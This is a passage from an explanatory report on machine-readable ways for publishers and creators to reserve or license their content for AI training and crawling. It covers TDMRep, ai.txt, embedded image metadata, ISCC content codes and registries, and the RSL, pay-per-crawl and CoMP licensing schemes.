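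Opponents have used this status against the protocol. Project DISCO, a policy site that represents technology companies' interests, calls TDMRep "entirely unworkable" and says its governance is unbalanced. It also thought that none of the seven opt-out methods the European Commission was considering was fit for purpose. The complaint about balance has some basis, since most of the 45 people who had joined by 2023 came from publishing. But the chairs had delayed the first meeting in 2021 while they waited for companies that mine text to join, and in August 2022 Le Meur (2022) was still looking for some.

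Few news publishers use TDMRep. IPTC, which checks publishers' sites for rights signals, lists 6 of 502 publishers (1.2%), including itself, as having the file on its */.well-known/tdmrep.json* page. Its *TDMRep* page lists 9 of 547 (1.6%) as having the page tag. The Chicago Tribune is on both lists, which leaves 14 different publishers, half of them French. The counts do not cover HTTP headers.

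*Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt*, by ScrapingBee, which sells web-scraping tools, gives a higher figure. It found some form of TDMRep on 21% of the sites it scanned, but it scanned only 42, and 74% of those blocked an AI crawler.

Scholarly publishers have adopted it more widely. *TDMRep Adopters*, the W3C group's list, names 30 of them, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and IEEE, and all 30 link to a policy. Journal publishers already sell access to their text, so they may have more use for a licensing contact than newspapers do. Atypon, which hosts publishers' content, lets its customers switch the protocol on, and the German distributor Bookwire puts the reservation in every e-book it distributes. The adopters list depends on what publishers report, and in November 2025 Marangoni, one of the group's chairs, asked members for updated data on the protocol's use.

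The evidence that AI companies read the signal is much weaker. The adopters' list contains publishers and distributors but no AI company. The only reader the specification names is an interface run by Spawning, which apparently shut down in 2025. In slides from a November 2025 meeting, archived by W3C (2025), the group asserts that AI providers cannot ignore TDMRep and cites the EU's code of practice for AI developers. That argument is about companies' obligations and doesn't show that any of them complies.

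Low adoption also gives crawler operators a reason not to check for tdmrep.json. If a crawl covered one million sites and they had adopted the file at the rate in IPTC's sample, about 988,000 requests for it would find nothing. Crawlers rarely have this problem with robots.txt because most sites have one.

### Rival files and files that describe services

Two unrelated permission formats are called **ai.txt**. Spawning's version, from 2023, sat at the top level of a site and set AI training permissions for each type of file, such as images or text. According to ScrapingBee, it refused permission by default.

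Cardillo proposed the newer ai.txt in June 2026, with a companion file, ai.json, that states the same terms in a stricter format. Site operators can allow or deny training, scraping, indexing and caching. They can also name a licence, link to a price page, require credit and set different rules for each crawler. Compliance is voluntary. If a site's file has no line on training, the default is to deny training, whereas under the IETF drafts silence expresses no preference.

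Cardillo's sample file for a news site allows training on free articles and denies it on premium ones, then adds a block for Anthropic's ClaudeBot containing "Training: allow". Because rules for a named crawler override those for the site, the block apparently opens the premium articles to ClaudeBot as well. The draft does not specify what a company should do if ai.txt contradicts robots.txt.

Cardillo asked IANA to register both names, but neither was in the official registry, *Well-Known URIs* (2010), when IANA updated it on 7 October 2026. One obstacle is that IANA's registration instructions call for a stable specification, and Cardillo's draft expires on 14 December 2026. Another is that the name "ai.txt" is very general. In February, Nottingham, who reviews requests for the registry and co-chairs the AI Preferences group, published *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (2026),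 a proposed replacement for the 2019 standard. A later version of the draft would let reviewers refuse to provisionally register a commonly used term if doing so could pre-empt a future standards effort, even one that hasn't started. If that rule takes effect, "ai.txt" would be an obvious candidate for refusal.

The name tdmrep.json is more specific, and IANA registered it provisionally in February 2024. Under Nottingham's proposal, reviewers could consult the community and then remove a provisional name that was not in broad use a year or more after registration.

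**llms.txt** describes a site for language models but contains no permissions, so publishing one neither allows nor refuses training. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026), from a company that sells search-marketing software, checked the most popular domains on 18 September 2026 and confirmed the file or its full-text variant on 9.3% of the top 1,000 and 8.3% of the top 10,000. Almost half of the checks on the top 1,000 were inconclusive, and the share among the rest was 17.7%. Even on the lower figure, llms.txt seems to be more common than tdmrep.json, though the two samples differ.

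**Agent description files** let programs find out what services a site offers. Cardillo distinguishes ai.txt, which covers what a site allows, from agents.txt, which lists what agents can do there and how they log in. The file agent-card.json describes an AI agent that other agents can contact through the A2A protocol. IANA registered it permanently in August 2025, a firmer status than tdmrep.json has, but it does not set terms for reading or training on the site's pages.

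An API catalogue, which the IETF standardized as *api-catalog*, lists a site's interfaces for other software and comes closest to carrying permissions. A November 2024 draft of the standard recommended including information such as usage policies, and Website Spec's example links to a Creative Commons licence. A program would have to follow the link to learn the terms, which might apply only to the interface.

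API catalogues and server cards for the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside tools, appeared on fewer than 15 of the 200,000 most popular domains, according to a sysdesign-wiki summary of Cloudflare's April 2026 figures.

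## ISO standards that attach terms to the work itself

Rules in robots.txt and tdmrep.json do not apply to copies of the content on other sites. Open Future (2024) considers such location-based signals simpler and cheaper for rights holders who run their own sites. The freelancer who took the flood photograph needs a work-based signal, which applies to the photograph wherever copies appear.

Suppose the newspaper uses robots.txt to refuse AI training, and the freelancer has also written a refusal into the photograph's file. A local blog downloads the file and reposts it unchanged. A reader then shares the photograph on a social network, which shrinks it and discards the data stored with it.

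| Signal | On the newspaper's site | On the blog | On the social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's robots.txt or header | Applies | Lost | Lost |
| Refusal inside the file | Present | Present | Lost |
| Refusal in a registry that recognizes the picture | Found | Found | Found, if the shrunken copy is similar enough |

An article in a downloaded dataset is in much the same position as the copy on the social network. The dataset may record the address the text came from, but it usually lacks the server's headers.

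### Terms inside the file

Photographers have embedded captions and credits in their image files for years. In October 2023 IPTC's members approved a "Data Mining" field for this embedded data, according to IPTC's *Exclude images from generative AI*. The field's values come from the PLUS Coalition's vocabulary for image licences.

The freelancer opens the photograph in an editing program and picks a value from a list that includes "Allowed", "Prohibited for AI/ML training", "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training" and "Prohibited". The program stores the choice as a code. The code for prohibiting generative training is DMI-PROHIBITED-GENAIMLTRAINING, according to *Block AI from using individual images*, a guide from Pixsy, a company that pursues image copyright claims. That value is close to "train-ai=n" in the IETF vocabulary. No value deals specifically with grounding, so the freelancer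 cannot allow training while refusing AI answers.

Leaving the field empty does not grant permission. Under the PLUS definition, which a user quoted in Adobe Community's *Add support for IPTC PLUS Coalition generative AI ML training metadata* while asking Adobe to support the field in Photoshop, local law may also override the chosen value. Photo Mechanic, a program for sorting and captioning photographs, already offers the field, according to Camera Bits' *Now in Photo Mechanic*.

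Anyone who can edit the file can change the field. Content Credentials, a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), make such changes detectable. Software records a file's origin and editing history in a digitally signed "manifest". If someone later alters an entry, the signature no longer matches.

Version 1.3 of the C2PA specification let a manifest carry separate refusals of data mining, AI training and generative training. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), has a protocol that adds rights reservations on top of C2PA. But a signature proves only who signed, and Project DISCO points out that it may come from a camera or a program, which doesn't establish who owns the copyright. Project DISCO also warns that tying a creator's identity to a file could endanger journalists and whistleblowers.

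JPEG Trust, from the committee behind the JPEG image format, also uses secure annotations to record a file's history. The committee says the project grew out of concerns about misinformation. The project's scope now includes intellectual property rights, so the freelancer's terms could in principle be recorded alongside the photograph's origin.

All of these methods fail when the data is removed. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a paper from a German technology industry association, says that metadata is widely removed and that publishers are among those who remove it. The newspaper's own publishing system could therefore delete the freelancer's refusal before any crawler sees the photograph. Project DISCO says web platforms routinely remove metadata when they compress files. Both organisations oppose these opt-out methods, but supporters of registries make the same complaint, so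 the problem is not really in dispute. None of them measures how often metadata is removed.

Few people use the signed version. Based on reports from its members, Bitkom estimates that fewer than 50 images carry a C2PA mining refusal.

### A code computed from the content

The other remedy is to compute an identifier from the photograph without changing the file. Anyone with a copy can repeat the computation and look up the result. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which ISO published as ISO 24138 in May 2024, specifies how to compute such identifiers for text, images, audio and video.

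ISO's *Information and documentation — International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024) explains that people derive the codes from the content, so two people can arrive at the same code without contacting each other. No office issues the codes, whereas an agency assigns a book its ISBN.

An ordinary hash, the usual kind of computed fingerprint, is no use for the shrunken photograph because changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different result. ISCC includes hashes that change only a little when the content does. Pan, in *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Image*, a draft contributed to the ISO work, gives the steps for a picture:

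1. The program turns the picture upright, fills transparent areas with white and trims borders of a single colour.
2. It converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of light and dark wave patterns, from broad to fine. Each value in the result gives the strength of one pattern.
4. It takes the 64 values for the broadest patterns and finds their median, the middle value.
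5. It writes 1 for each value above the median and 0 for each of the others, which makes a 64-bit code.

Saving a smaller copy mainly damages fine detail, which the program has already discarded. The broad patterns shift slightly, and a bit changes only if its value crosses the median. An invented example with six values shows the effect:

| File | Values | Median | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90, 40, 22, 18, 3, −15 | 20 | 111000 |
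| Smaller copy | 88, 41, 19, 21, 4, −14 | 20 | 110100 |

All six values changed, but only the two nearest the median crossed it. The two codes therefore differ at two positions, and this count is called their Hamming distance. The codes of unrelated pictures would differ in about half of their bits.

A complete ISCC usually combines several such codes, called units, each computed from a different aspect of the file.

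| Unit | Computed from | Blog's identical file | Social network's smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | Title and other description | Same | Different if the description is gone |
| Content-Code | The picture itself | Same | Close |
| Data-Code | The file's bytes, allowing for small changes | Same | Probably very different |
| Instance-Code | The file's exact bytes | Same | Different |

To compare two files, a program first checks whether their Instance-Codes are identical, which means the files are too. If they differ, the program measures the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between two codes, according to the ISCC project's draft. *Introducing the Newest ISO Identifier Standard* (2024), from NISO, an American standards organisation for libraries and publishers, gives the example of an e-book with one edited page. An ordinary hash would make the two editions look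 unrelated, while ISCC can estimate how similar they are.

However, strangers may not always get the same code. Pan's draft determines the code only from the 32 × 32 greyscale picture onward, so two programs that shrink the photograph differently can produce slightly different codes. The draft advises people who want a guaranteed match to use the same tool for the preparatory steps.

### From a code to a declaration

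The code contains no terms. STM's *Rights Reservation*, guidance for scholarly publishers, notes that ISCC works in combination with a registry, and gives the one run by the company Liccium as an example. Posth and Richly, in *TDM-AI*, proposed a protocol that links preferences about AI training to ISCC codes. Sebastian Posth works for Liccium. With a registry of this kind, the freelancer's refusal could reach an AI company as follows:

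1. The freelancer's software computes the photograph's code and sends it to the registry with a refusal of training and a digital signature.
2. Months later, the AI company prepares a dataset that contains the shrunken copy from the social network. It computes that copy's code.
3. The company sends the code to the registry, which searches for registered codes within a set distance.
4. The registry returns the freelancer's declaration, and the company drops the photograph or asks for a licence.

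The freelancer can change the declaration at any time, and the change applies to every copy, whereas terms inside a file cannot change after the file has left the freelancer's computer. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* describes this as the main advantage in its discussion of a feasibility study that the European Commission published in July 2026.

However, the company has to obtain the photograph before it can compute the code, so a registry like this can keep a work out of a training run but can't prevent the initial copying. The Commission's study therefore also describes a list of websites whose owners have opted out, which companies would check before they crawl. That list would work much like robots.txt and would not use ISCC.

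Embedded terms and computed codes can also be used together. In October 2026 ISCC developers released software that creates a "soft binding", an entry in a C2PA manifest that contains the file's ISCC. If a platform strips the manifest from a copy, a program can compute the copy's ISCC and search for the manifest that contains a similar code. This requires a searchable store of manifests. The ISO working group behind ISCC was writing a technical report on soft binding, according to *How the STM community is reserving its rights* (Wilmshurst, 2025).

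### False and missed matches

Matching two codes requires a threshold for how close they must be. Bitkom objects that nobody has properly defined this threshold, and that even modest error rates would produce huge numbers of mistakes across the web. Bitkom cites no tests, but a rough calculation supports its concern.

A 64-bit image code normally has 32 ones and 32 zeros because the median splits the values in half. Suppose the codes of unrelated photographs were random arrangements of those bits. If a company checked one billion images against a registry of 100 million photographs, it would make 10¹⁷ comparisons.

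| Bits that may differ | Chance that two unrelated photographs match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.8 billion billion | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 in 7 trillion | 13,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 72 million |

If the registry accepts only identical codes, it will miss many resaved copies, but allowing eight bits to differ will make the company wrongly match up to 7% of its images. Real photographs would produce more false matches than random codes, since thousands of people photograph the same landmarks from the same spot. Pan's draft also defines a 256-bit image code, which would make chance matches far rarer, but the combined ISCC keeps only the first 64 bits of each unit. To use the longer code, a registry has to store it separately.

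Some of these errors do more harm than others. If a false match leads a company to drop a photograph that nobody registered, it loses one image among a billion. But if the match returns somebody else's permission, the company may train on a photograph whose owner has refused. A cautious company could accept loose matches for refusals and require much closer ones for permissions.

The code also misses some copies. Kluwer Copyright Blog lists cropping among the changes that layered fingerprints can survive, but Pan's draft lists only format conversion, scaling, compression and minor edits as changes the image code will withstand. Cropping the left third off the flood photograph would stretch the rest to fill the 32 × 32 square and change the broad patterns. ISCC's developers acknowledge that the present image code cannot match some variations, and they are experimenting with another unit that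 compares what pictures show.

### Who may register a claim

ISO designed the code to refer to a file "without any implication about ownership". Anyone with a copy of the flood photograph, including the blog, can compute its code. If a registry accepted every submission, the blog could declare the photograph open to training. Bitkom says Spawning's former registry had no robust check of identity or ownership.

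If the registry requires verified signatures, the freelancer can find out who made a false claim, but the signature doesn't prove that the signer owned the photograph. The Commission's study proposes that a registry should not "adjudicate ownership" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*), though the study does discuss procedures for complaints and disputes.

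A false refusal could also withdraw public domain material. Two museums that photograph the same old painting will produce similar codes, so one museum's refusal might block the other's freely usable picture. A register of free works could help expose such claims. *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an EU-funded prototype register of public domain and openly licensed works. A company that found the painting both there and in a register of refusals would at least know that the refusal was in doubt.

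The larger objection is that a registry's operator becomes a gatekeeper, deciding whose evidence is good enough, what a listing costs and whether the service stays online. Bitkom calls a central registry a single point of failure, and Spawning's closure ended the only lookup its users had. Creators also fear that voluntary registration would become compulsory in practice. If companies treated everything outside the registry as free to use, the freelancer would have to register thousands of photographs to keep the protection they already had.

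Supporters reply that a registry can be one option among several and need not be a single database. The Commission's study proposes keeping existing opt-outs alongside a registry and testing a central search tool linked to registers run by industry or national bodies, according to Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*. *Why content needs a fingerprint, not just a watermark*, by DW Innovation at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes a network of registries with no central server. Since anyone can compute an ISCC, a rights holder could move a declaration to another registry without a new identifier.

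This addresses the worry about a single owner better than the worry about compulsory registration. Several registers can survive the closure of one of them, and a photographers' association may judge photographers' claims better than a general office. But companies would need a search tool to avoid querying each register, and whoever runs it would still decide which registers to include. Registration stays voluntary only if a rule outside the registry says that a missing entry does not cancel a refusal made elsewhere. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* adds that the system would be expensive to build and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

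### What ISO has standardized

ISO has approved little of this, according to its catalogue. Its drafts pass through numbered stages. A committee draft (CD) goes to the responsible committee, and a draft international standard (DIS) goes to ISO's national members for comment and a vote.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 24138 | ISCC | Published May 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 21617-1 | JPEG Trust, core | Published January 2025; second edition August 2026 |
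| ISO/IEC 21617-2, -3 and -4 | JPEG Trust profiles, watermarks and reference software | Drafts in mid-2026 |
| ISO 22144 | C2PA Content Credentials | Draft since January 2025 |
| ISO 32008 | Content Credentials in PDF files | Committee draft; comments closed August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 26080-1 | Vocabulary for media authenticity | Committee draft |

The IPTC field is not an ISO standard. XMP, the general format for embedding such data in files, is one, but it does not define the list of training permissions.

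The C2PA text reached ISO as a finished industry specification. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* said the draft was on a fast track and would be published after a positive vote. In July 2026, *Authenticity of information*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still listed it as a planned document and labelled it a committee draft. That stage comes before a draft international standard (DIS), which suggests that the fast track failed or that ISO sent the text back for more work. The description of the document covers manifests, signatures and trust but does not mention mining.

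ISO 24138 does not define a way to reserve AI training or mining rights, and ISO states that the standard does not cover the registration of codes either. JPEG Trust comes closest to defining such a reservation. The abstract of *Information technology — JPEG Trust — Part 1* (2025) covers authenticity, provenance and integrity, and that of the second edition (2026) adds attribution and intellectual property rights. Neither abstract mentions training. Bitkom wrote in January 2026 that the second edition was planned to embed assertions like those of CAWG, which would allow an ISO format to carry a refusal of mining. Bitkom also complained that the standard covers only JPEG files, although ISO's abstract refers to media assets in general.

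Two decades earlier, in 2004, ISO had published the Rights Expression Language, ISO/IEC 21000-5, as part of MPEG-21, a series from the committee best known for video formats. A licence in this language contains grants, each of which identifies a person or device, an action, a work and any conditions. A grant could allow one subscriber to print the flood photograph twice before the end of the year. The language has actions such as playing, printing and adapting but none for mining or training.

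The MPEG-21 Rights Expression Language itself found little use, although Microsoft used XrML, the ContentGuard language it was based on, in software that controlled who could open a company's documents. The mobile phone industry chose ODRL, the language that TDMRep policies now use, for its copy protection. MPEG-21's designers also had in mind software that enforces the terms, such as a music player that refuses to play a song without a valid licence, but crawlers don't run such software.

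## Signals that carry licence terms and prices

Since 2025 several groups have proposed licensing schemes in which a publisher's server can withhold a page until a crawler's operator accepts the terms or pays.

Publishers who back these schemes want to do more than allow or refuse use of their work, because neither earns them anything. If the newspaper refuses to let AI systems use the flood article in answers, it loses the few readers who would have followed a link, but if it agrees, most people may read only the answer. Large publishers can sell their articles by contract, but most sites have no one to negotiate. A TDMRep policy gives an AI company an address to write to, but the company still has to exchange emails with each publisher. Under the newer schemes, a program would find the price, accept it and pay.

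### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the most detailed of these schemes, began in September 2025. Its founders include Eckart Walther, who co-created the RSS format for news feeds, and Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) dates from 10 December. A site can adopt it with one line in robots.txt:

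```
License: https://www.paper.example/licence.xml
```

The License line gives the address of a licence file and has no effect on which pages a crawler may fetch. If it is outside every group, it applies to all crawlers except those whose own group contains a different License line. The newspaper therefore doesn't have to repeat it in its GPTBot group, though it would have to repeat the IETF's Content-Usage line. A publisher can also link to the licence from an HTTP header or a page tag, or embed it in a news feed, an e-book or an image. The freelancer could embed terms in the flood photograph, which TDMRep does not allow, but platforms that strip embedded data would remove them.

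A crawler may rely on its copy of the licence for 30 days unless the file sets a different limit. If a newspaper raises its price, some crawlers could keep using the old one for up to a month.

The file uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with tags. It lists the pages it covers, the uses it permits or prohibits, and the payment due. Three of the usage terms ("ai-train", "ai-input" and "search") come from Cloudflare's Content Signals. RSL adds "ai-index" for including a page in an AI system's retrieval database, "ai-all" for any use by an AI system, and "all" for any automated processing. The term "ai-all" may reach further than publishers intend. The committee's example bans "ai-all" but permits ordinary search, yet search engines now use AI, and the definition of "ai-all" includes indexing.

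RSL has eight payment types. They differ in whether a publisher can tell that a payment is due.

| Type | What the licensee owes | Who can tell that it is due |
|---|---|---|
| purchase | One payment | Both sides |
| subscription | Regular payments | Both sides |
| crawl | A payment for each fetch | Both sides, from server records |
| training | A payment each time the company trains on the content | The AI company |
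| use | A payment each time the content contributes to an AI output | The AI company |
| attribution | Visible credit and a working link | Anyone who sees the output |
| contribution | Money or help in kind, in good faith | No one exactly |
| free | Nothing | Not applicable |

Payment for each use follows an article's value most closely, since one article could be used in a million answers, but only the AI company knows the count. RSL therefore lets a publisher demand usage reports, and a company that can't produce them in the required form has no licence. The committee's example uses a reporting format labelled "spur", apparently after SPUR, a publishers' coalition that is setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. More than 40 organisations, including AFP and The Economist, joined it in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

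### One crawler that accepts and one that does not

Suppose the newspaper wants to admit search engines for free and charge AI companies 1.5 cents for each article they fetch for use in answers. Its licence file could read:

```
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/news/" server="https://licences.example">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">search</permits>
    </license>
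    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
      <payment type="crawl">
        <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
      </payment>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

The first licence is free because it has no payment tag. A licence with a list of permitted uses covers only those uses. Neither licence lists training, so neither permits it. If the newspaper had written only the second licence, it would not have permitted search either.

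The first crawler belongs to a company that wants the flood article for its chatbot's answers and accepts the price.

1. The crawler requests robots.txt, finds the License line and fetches the licence file.
2. It finds that /news/flood falls under /news/ and that the second licence covers the use its operator has in mind.
3. It sends the text of that licence to the licence server at licences.example, with an ID and a secret that the operator received when it registered there.
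4. The licence server returns a token, a string of characters that represents the licence, and states how long the token will last.
5. The crawler requests the article with the token in an HTTP header.
6. The newspaper's server checks the token, either itself or by asking the licence server, and sends the article.

The company now owes 1.5 cents, and would owe $150 for 10,000 articles. RSL leaves registration and billing to whoever runs the licence server, so the company must open an account before any of these steps can run automatically.

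The second crawler's operator does not accept the terms, and its crawler requests the article without a token. If the newspaper's server enforces RSL, it replies with a link to the licence and an error, either 401 if the crawler lacks valid credentials or 402 if it has not paid. But the token system is optional in RSL. If the newspaper has published only the licence file, its server sends the article, and the newspaper can only complain afterwards under copyright or contract law.

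Enforcement is harder than the example suggests, because readers' browsers have no tokens either. The server has to tell crawlers from people, and a crawler can pose as a browser. The committee recommends pairing tokens with a bot-management service, which publishers often buy from a content delivery network (CDN), a company that passes a site's pages to visitors through its own servers. Metz writes in *Licensing the Web*, a September 2025 comparison, that RSL's enforcement depends on such partners, the first of which was the CDN Fastly.

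Strict enforcement would also remove the newspaper from any search engine that hadn't registered, unless the newspaper exempted search crawlers from the check. Because the file names a licence server, RSL requires a token even for the free licence.

### Pay-per-crawl and HTTP 402

The HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", had long existed but was little used. Cloudflare built a payment system on it and opened a private beta on 1 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access* (2025). Publishers can let crawlers in for free, charge them or block them.

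When a crawler requests a page that has a price, the server returns a 402 response that includes the price. The crawler can then repeat the request with an offer. It can also include the most it will pay in its first request, which saves a round trip. Cloudflare describes how the server treats each offer. If the newspaper charges one cent per article, the results are:

| Crawler's request | Server's response |
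|---|---|
| No offer | 402, with a price of $0.01 |
| Exact price of $0.01 | The article, and a charge of $0.01 |
| Maximum price of $0.02 | The article, and a charge of $0.01 |
| Maximum price of $0.005 | 402, with a price of $0.01 |

To pay, a crawler's operator needs a Cloudflare account, cryptographic proof of the crawler's identity and a link to the payments company Stripe, according to Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*. Cloudflare does the checking, so the publisher needs no licence server. But the system works only for sites that use Cloudflare, and the price is per fetch, so one cent buys the flood article whether the company quotes it once or uses it in every answer about floods.

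RSL could supply the missing terms. A 402 response can link to an RSL licence, and a licence can name x402, a protocol for paying through 402 responses, as its payment method. Cloudflare's Will Allen welcomed that combination when RSL 1.0 came out.

### CoMP: a contract before the crawl

IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for digital advertising, first worked on an interface for language models to collect publishers' content. It then widened the project into the Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP), according to MediaPost's *The New Deal*. It released version 1.0 for public comment on 10 March 2026, with comments due by 9 April (IAB Tech Lab, 2026).

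In CoMP the two sides agree terms before crawling starts, whereas in RSL a crawler can first encounter the terms when it reaches the site. The newspaper would describe its content in CoMP's format, and an AI company would negotiate a price with it directly or through a marketplace. The company's systems would then collect the articles through a standard interface, so neither side would have to build a new connection for every deal. MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes Machine-Readable Tag Allowing LLMs To Crawl Content* (2026) quotes Hillary Slattery of the Tech Lab as saying that publishers must already be blocking crawlers at their CDN or a similar point. CoMP does no blocking itself, so it relies on that block to stop crawlers without a contract. The Tech Lab will not run a market or collect money.

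CoMP is not yet widely used. *IAB Tech Lab CoMP*, an entry in datalicenses.pages.dev's tracker of licensing schemes, still lists the protocol as "In progress". The latest event listed is the opening of the comment period, so CoMP apparently remained a draft months after comments closed.

### CC signals: credit or contribution in return

Some sites want something other than a fee. Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose licences many people use to share their work freely, started CC signals to encourage AI companies to give something back to the people whose shared work they use. In December 2025 it worked with RSL's designers to turn the idea into the "contribution" payment type. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025) calls this the first application of CC signals.

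A volunteer-run site on the history of the flood could use it to allow training in return for support:

```
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
  <payment type="contribution"/>
</license>
```

The company could give money or help in kind, either to the site or to the wider body of freely available work. The attribution type is for publishers who want visible credit and a link. Credit works better for AI answers, which can link to a few sources, than for training, because a model's output can rarely be traced to particular pages.

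The announcement overstates what the signal does when it claims that creators can now "mandate" contributions without closing access. A site that stays open can't withhold access from a company that contributes nothing, and RSL doesn't define how much counts as a good-faith contribution. CC signals may work as a norm if enough companies want to look like fair partners, but they are the easiest of these schemes to ignore.

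### Who sets the terms and who collects

RSL's founders also created a nonprofit, the RSL Collective, to license many publishers' content together. In November 2026 it began operating as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). An AI company pays the ILC one fee for access to all the publishers' content, and the ILC divides the money among them. Music rights groups license songs in a similar way.

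The collective would greatly reduce the number of contracts, since each publisher and each AI company would need only one agreement with it. RSL supports this through a tag that gives the web address of a shared licence. A company that accepts the licence gains access to all content whose RSL file gives the same address.

Google has its own scheme in which it decides, as the buyer, what content is worth. It pays publishers when it judges that their content "significantly" contributed to an AI answer (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Participants see a monthly sum in Search Console, but not how Google calculated it.

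| Scheme | Who sets the terms | Who collects | Must a CDN take part? | AI buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSL licence file | The publisher | The publisher or its licence server | No, but blocking usually needs one | None complied as of autumn 2025 |
| ILC | The collective, by agreement with the licensee | The collective, which plans to keep a share | Not for the contract | Yahoo, for its Scout answer engine |
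| Cloudflare pay-per-crawl | The publisher sets a price per request | Payment runs through Cloudflare and Stripe | Yes, Cloudflare | Covers many companies' crawlers, which does not commit them to pay |
| CoMP | Both sides, in advance | The publisher or a marketplace | CoMP assumes blocking at a CDN or similar | Draft, not widely deployed |
| CC signals in RSL | The creator | No designated collector | No | None named at launch |
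| Google's pilot | Google | Google pays the publisher | No | Google |

In all of these schemes the money goes first to whoever publishes the terms or holds the rights. The newspaper's licence covers everything under /news/, which could include the freelancer's photograph if the newspaper keeps it there. RSL lets a publisher attest to its authority over the content but doesn't require anyone to check. Paying the rights holder may not help creators who have signed their rights away. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on research that makes this point about licensing under the EU directive, where fees go to rights holders who are not necessarily the authors.

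### Endorsements and commitments to pay

More than 1,500 media organisations, brands and technology companies had endorsed RSL by December 2025, including The Associated Press and Stack Overflow. When the ILC launched in November 2026, it described itself as a group of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*).

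An endorsement requires almost nothing of a publisher. In Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*, from autumn 2025, an executive at Arena Group said that joining might not amount to much if AI companies could not be made to comply, but saw "no downside to participating". Few publishers have added the signal. IPTC's *RSL — License* lists 2 of 502 publishers with a License line in robots.txt, Bild and The Guardian. Even TDMRep's file was more common, with 6. IPTC's count leaves out licences in headers or pages, but robots.txt is the simplest place to put one.

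No AI company was complying with RSL in autumn 2025. Leeds told Digiday that the collective was signing up publishers first and would approach AI companies later. Yahoo became the first licensee a year later. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, which Leeds declined to disclose. The collective divides the fee according to how Scout uses each publisher's content.

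Yahoo's agreement is weak evidence that outsiders will pay, because Yahoo has backed RSL since the launch, one of its employees helped edit the specification, and it publishes news itself. The agreement shows that the collective can sell a licence to a large company, but not that a company with no stake in publishing will buy one. It also doesn't show that Scout's crawler reads RSL files, and a blanket contract makes that less necessary.

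Some of the largest figures in circulation are counts of payment requests or estimates of possible revenue, not actual income. Allen said in December 2025 that Cloudflare's customers sent more than a billion payment requests a day through 402 responses, but a crawler that receives one can leave without paying. On the day the ILC launched, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was then an ILC licensee.

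### Deals, lawsuits and the format

Sceptics can point out that the money so far has come from licensing deals that required no file format. Rob Kelly, who writes about media and AI, has logged 99 of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). One, between News Corp and OpenAI, is worth $250 million over five years. At RSL's sample price of 1.5 cents per crawl, News Corp would need about 3.3 billion paid crawls a year to earn as much.

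Litigation can also lead to payment. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI through a commercial deal. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that in June 2026 other publishers planned to add search-only contracts to their website terms, bill AI companies for unwanted scraping and sue those that did not pay. A machine-readable licence might help them show that a company had notice of the terms, but their claims depend on the law.

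Legal uncertainty also holds the market back. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that companies won't build a system to pay for training data that a US court might soon declare free to use. Demand has shifted towards content used in AI answers. By Kelly's count, the great majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals.

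Pachal gives another reason to doubt that better formats would bring in money. Brokers already scrape publishers' pages and sell the results to AI companies and other businesses, a trade that one estimate puts at about $1 billion. These customers are willing to pay, but little of what they spend reaches publishers. A broker that ignores robots.txt will also ignore a License line in it, so a listed price has no effect on that broker until the publisher can block it. The price may also be low. Pachal cites the argument that most content is interchangeable; for example, an AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe.

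The case for a format is that private deals don't reach most publishers. Leeds argues that an AI company can't call every site and draft a contract with each. Kelly says medium-sized publishers are squeezed because they lack the lawyers of the large ones but, unlike many small sites, want more than to be discovered. The ILC's one agreement with Yahoo is open to publishers of all sizes. So blocking and lawsuits probably do more than any format to determine whether AI companies pay, while a shared licence affects how many publishers are paid once they do.

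### How quickly industry bodies move

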